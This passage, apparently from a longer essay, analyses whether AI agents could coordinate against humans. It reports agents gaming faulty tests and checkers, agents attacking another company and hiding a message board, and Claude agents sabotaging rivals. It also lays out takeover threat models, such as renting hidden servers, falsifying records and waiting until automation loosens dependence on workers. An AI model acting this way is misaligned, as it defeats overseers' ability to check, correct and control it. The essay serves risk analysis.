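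Some of these assumptions are out of date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the computation behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. The largest known runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so at that rate a run of 10³⁰ operations would come in about 2031. The idea that AI will reach human level at a single moment is even more out of date. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has rewritten a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks, but that models still struggle to make reliable decisions when they have to interact with their surroundings.

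If AI systems that could replace a remote worker arrived earlier, there would be fewer copies at first, because Karnofsky's number depends on the size of the training run. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations had produced such a system, and each copy took the same amount of computation to run, his calculation would give about 160,000 copies, roughly the staff of one very large company. The number also depends on how much computation each copy needs. Models now do better on hard problems when they generate long chains of reasoning first, and if a copy needed ten times as much computation to match a person, there would be a tenth as many copies.

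But Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of the computation for a given AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, the money that once ran 160,000 copies would run about 160 million five years later. So even if Karnofsky's figure is a thousand times too high, it could still come true a few years late. The weaker part of his argument is the assumption that the copies would coordinate, which he made for the sake of argument.

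### What copies have that people lack

Grace guessed that AI systems would coordinate better than people, and there are some good reasons to expect this. Human groups spend much of their effort getting members to take part. An AI agent needs no wage and doesn't get tired or frightened, so an organiser doesn't have to pay or threaten it, though somebody still has to pay for its chips and electricity.

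Raising and training a human expert takes decades, but a developer can make as many copies of a trained model as there are computers to run them. Every copy starts with the same share of humanity's accumulated knowledge, since they all learned from the same text. If the copies also aim at the same outcome in the world, the free-rider problem disappears, because none of them gains by leaving the work to the others.

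Identical training does not guarantee that copies of an AI system will cooperate. If each copy aims for a high score on its own task, they have the same goal in one sense, but they are rivals whenever only one can get a high score, like two people who both want the last seat on a bus.

Copies can also communicate much faster than people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI in charge of an organisation could talk more or less directly to every member, so it would need fewer layers of management. It might do without most of the thousand or so supervisors that a human leader of 10,000 people needs, but the members' reports would still have to be read. If 10,000 agents each wrote a thousand words an hour, the leader would receive ten million words an hour. It would need many copies of itself to read them all, or it would have to rely on summaries, which leave out information just as supervisors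 do.

It is less clear whether similar models gain anything from working together beyond getting more work done at once. Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human organisations to working in parallel and to the variety that comes from specialising. Copies of a model can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much a group of near-identical models can gain from variety. They consider most of the specialisation in today's AI groups superficial, because it consists of giving the same general model different instructions.

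Repeated attempts at a problem are more likely to succeed when they vary. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while for ten identical attempts it is still 20 per cent. Copies of a model fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary but they tend to miss the same things.

In an Anthropic experiment described in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), agents that coordinated their search for software weaknesses found about as many as agents working separately, once the researchers adjusted for the computation each group used. Anderson thinks coordination would help more in a real attack, where many agents could act before the defenders responded.

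### Two million agents on a social network

Large numbers of agents do not organise themselves just because they can talk to each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, define collective intelligence as a group achieving more than its best member could alone:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here fᵢ is what agent i produces alone, g is what the group produces, and I is how its members interact. Adding agents increases n, but if they never read each other's work, the group is no better than a collection of individuals.

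Li and colleagues looked for this on Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, to post three kinds of task. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be too hard for the best models. Others were school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts scattered among several comments. In the easiest, the next agent only had to continue a count.

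| Task | Posts | Posts that got no reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98% | 4 posts drew a correct answer |
| Scattered arithmetic | 103 | 90% | 11 of 17 replies were correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued the count |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. The network answered about 0.2 per cent correctly. Even on the 35 questions that got replies, the network did worse than either model, and reading a whole discussion gave a correct answer less often than picking out its best comment. Three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many agents praised the question without trying to answer it.

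This is good evidence that a large population of agents is not automatically a coalition, but much weaker evidence about what agents could do if someone organised them. Nobody had given these agents a common task, and most people would also ignore a stranger's exam question. The agents seem to have been able to solve the arithmetic problems, since 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were right.

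### The search by 950 Claude agents

Agents can accomplish a great deal when people do set them a common task. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a biological finding "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 agents had examined more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours. That is about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years of full-time work for one person. The agents found a pattern of repeated DNA near a known enzyme. The pattern resembled the repeats that had led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

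Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery, since nobody yet knew what the gene cluster did. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes the argument that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the same pattern and had discussed its unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not accuse anyone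 of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Outsiders can't determine how much guidance the agents had, but even by Anthropic's account, people had founded the laboratory, chosen the kind of thing to look for and tested the result. The work was also unusually easy to divide. Each agent's share was about 210 sequences, and an agent can examine one sequence without knowing much about the rest. The parts of a plan to seize power would depend on each other, and failures in one part would force changes in others.

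### How cheating spread between agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from each other that their users have forbidden. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six advanced models and two small open ones. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests accepted only a wrong answer. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

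In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Vaid varied what the record contained. The results below come from several experiments with the same model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
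| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The labels made a large difference, so the agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. One sentence in the instructions, saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. But many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected, which suggests that they were also learning how to cheat. In Granovetter's terms, most agents had a threshold of about one. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in one older model and from 17 to 58 per cent in a newer one.

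Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread must depend heavily on the task.

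Warnings worked well if they came early. When one of an agent's six teammates had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings, much as two refusals changed the behaviour of Milgram's volunteers. But once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

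The evidence is narrower than the total of 20,111 agents suggests, because four-fifths of them were sessions of a single OpenAI model and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But another study had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be unwise to conclude that one company's models are immune.

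A group of 100 Google DeepMind agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures behaved less uniformly. One agent found a way to make the checker accept fake proofs, and others found these proofs in a shared library while looking for good techniques. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14 per cent of the agents did so (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). According to the technology site tbreak, agents used the fakes to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, but about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked proofs, warned others, refused to take part or filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheats.

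### Whether imitation is shared alignment

Most of the cheating in Vaid's experiments doesn't count as shared alignment, because each agent was trying to pass its own test and none needed the others to succeed. Similarly, everyone on a street could learn from a neighbour how to cheat on their taxes without working towards a shared goal. A better test would be whether an agent accepts a worse result on its own task to help the group, which Vaid's experiments did not measure.

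A coalition could still get much of what it needs from agents that only imitate others. Rwandan attackers joined for many different reasons, but this did not make their victims any safer. If the behaviour that spreads is a step in a larger plan, agents that copy it help carry out the plan without sharing its aim. They may also stop as easily as they started. When a new agent took over with only written notes from an agent that had seen a cheat accepted, it cheated only slightly more often than when the earlier agent had seen an empty record (39 per cent against 32).

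An incident at OpenAI in 2026 came closer to real joint action. Anderson describes how agents in a test of hacking ability attacked another company, Hugging Face, and set up a hidden message board to share methods, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. The agents used each other's discoveries and might have failed without them, so they fit the definition of a coalition, at least while the attack lasted.

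The agents wanted only the answers to their test, and they seem to have looked for help mainly when they were stuck. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual monitoring and was using models with weaker restrictions on hacking, so we can't infer from the incident how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anderson found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others, but the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

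### Whether AI systems would take the same side

The economist Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubt that AI systems would combine against people, because different owners will use them for different and often opposed ends. One system will manage an investment fund while another works for a competing fund, and others will serve opposing armies. Each has more reason to side with its owner than with a rival's system, and both being software does not give them a common cause. Barnett expects AI systems with different goals to trade and compromise, much as people do, because fighting consumes a lot of resources.

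Hanson also argued, in a 2009 essay called *Prefer Law To Values*, that machines would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If they robbed humans, each machine would have reason to fear being robbed next, so they might respect our property to protect their own. Historical evidence only partly supports this. American settlers kept courts and contracts for each other while taking land from Native Americans, and few seem to have worried that their own farms would be next. A coalition can keep its laws and still leave outsiders unprotected if everyone can tell who the outsiders are.

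Karnofsky considered a version of the objection that says many companies and governments would have AI and so keep each other in check. He replied that this would not help if the systems had goals different from ours and were willing to work together, since only the total strength of each side would then matter. That is true, but Hanson and Barnett deny the assumption behind it. When a reader challenged him on this, Karnofsky conceded that there was no clear answer. He thought it at least reasonably likely that AI systems would share many goals, or find each other easier to deal with than humans, because developers would make them in very similar ways.

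Some evidence goes against him. In another Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents working on the same software had slightly different instructions about which programming language to convert it to. They tried to shut each other down, and some went on to sabotage their rivals with malicious programs. A trivial difference in instructions set these agents against each other even though they came from the same developer. If AI systems usually take their goals from their users, as these did, Hanson and Barnett are right to expect them to be as divided as their users.

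A hidden goal that came from training, however, could be shared by copies with different owners. Competing customers often rent the same model, so the investment fund and its rival may be using copies with identical training. If both copies were only pretending to serve, their owners' rivalry would do little to stop them from working together. Anderson also points out that a large group could turn all at once, without any long-standing goal, if something in a shared environment changed its members' behaviour. Having many systems would then offer little protection, as with copies that refuse orders together.

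Unrelated systems could also unite for a limited purpose, such as escaping human control, and fall out afterwards. Cortés and the Tlaxcalans allied against the Aztecs without wanting the same future for Mexico. But every member of such a plot could gain by betraying it, especially if people rewarded informers. If ten unrelated systems each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of them did would be only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). The case of the DeepMind whistleblowers suggests that the chance of a report could be higher, provided the agents can report to someone who will act.

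The objection is therefore stronger against a war between all machines and all humans than against a revolt by copies of one widely used model. Such a revolt would be reason enough to worry if that model did a large share of the world's work. Training could also affect how readily agents join a revolt. OpenAI believes that training agents to take direction from other agents contributed to the deference it saw in the Hugging Face attack, and companies have strong commercial reasons to do more of this training. Even if AI systems remained divided, a conflict between them could badly harm people.

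### Who would keep the machines running

To avoid being switched off, a rebellious coalition would need computers that its opponents could not easily find or reach. Karnofsky suggested that human allies could buy property and rent servers for it, or that the AI systems could falsify records so that a company believed its machines were doing ordinary work. He thought a modest amount of safe property could house a huge number of AI systems while they recruited more people and gained strength.

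That might be enough for a coalition to hide, but not to last. Power stations need fuel and repairs, chips wear out, and making new chips takes specialised factories with suppliers in many countries. If a coalition's chips lasted five years on average and it could not replace them, it would lose roughly a fifth of its computing power in the first year. Until robots can do all this work, a coalition that killed or drove away the workers would also destroy itself.

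This dependence gives people only limited power, because the coalition would not need most of these workers to support it. Staff at a power station keep it running for their wages, without asking what each customer does with the electricity. They would have to know something was wrong before they could refuse, and enough of them would have to refuse together to make a difference. A coalition that took control without killing anyone could also keep paying them, or threaten them as human rulers have done.

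An AI coalition might also wait. Karnofsky expected misaligned systems to behave well most of the time while people made more of them and gave them more to run, much as an unhappy population doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. Companies have good commercial reasons to automate mines, factories and power stations anyway, and each job they automated would leave the coalition dependent on fewer people.
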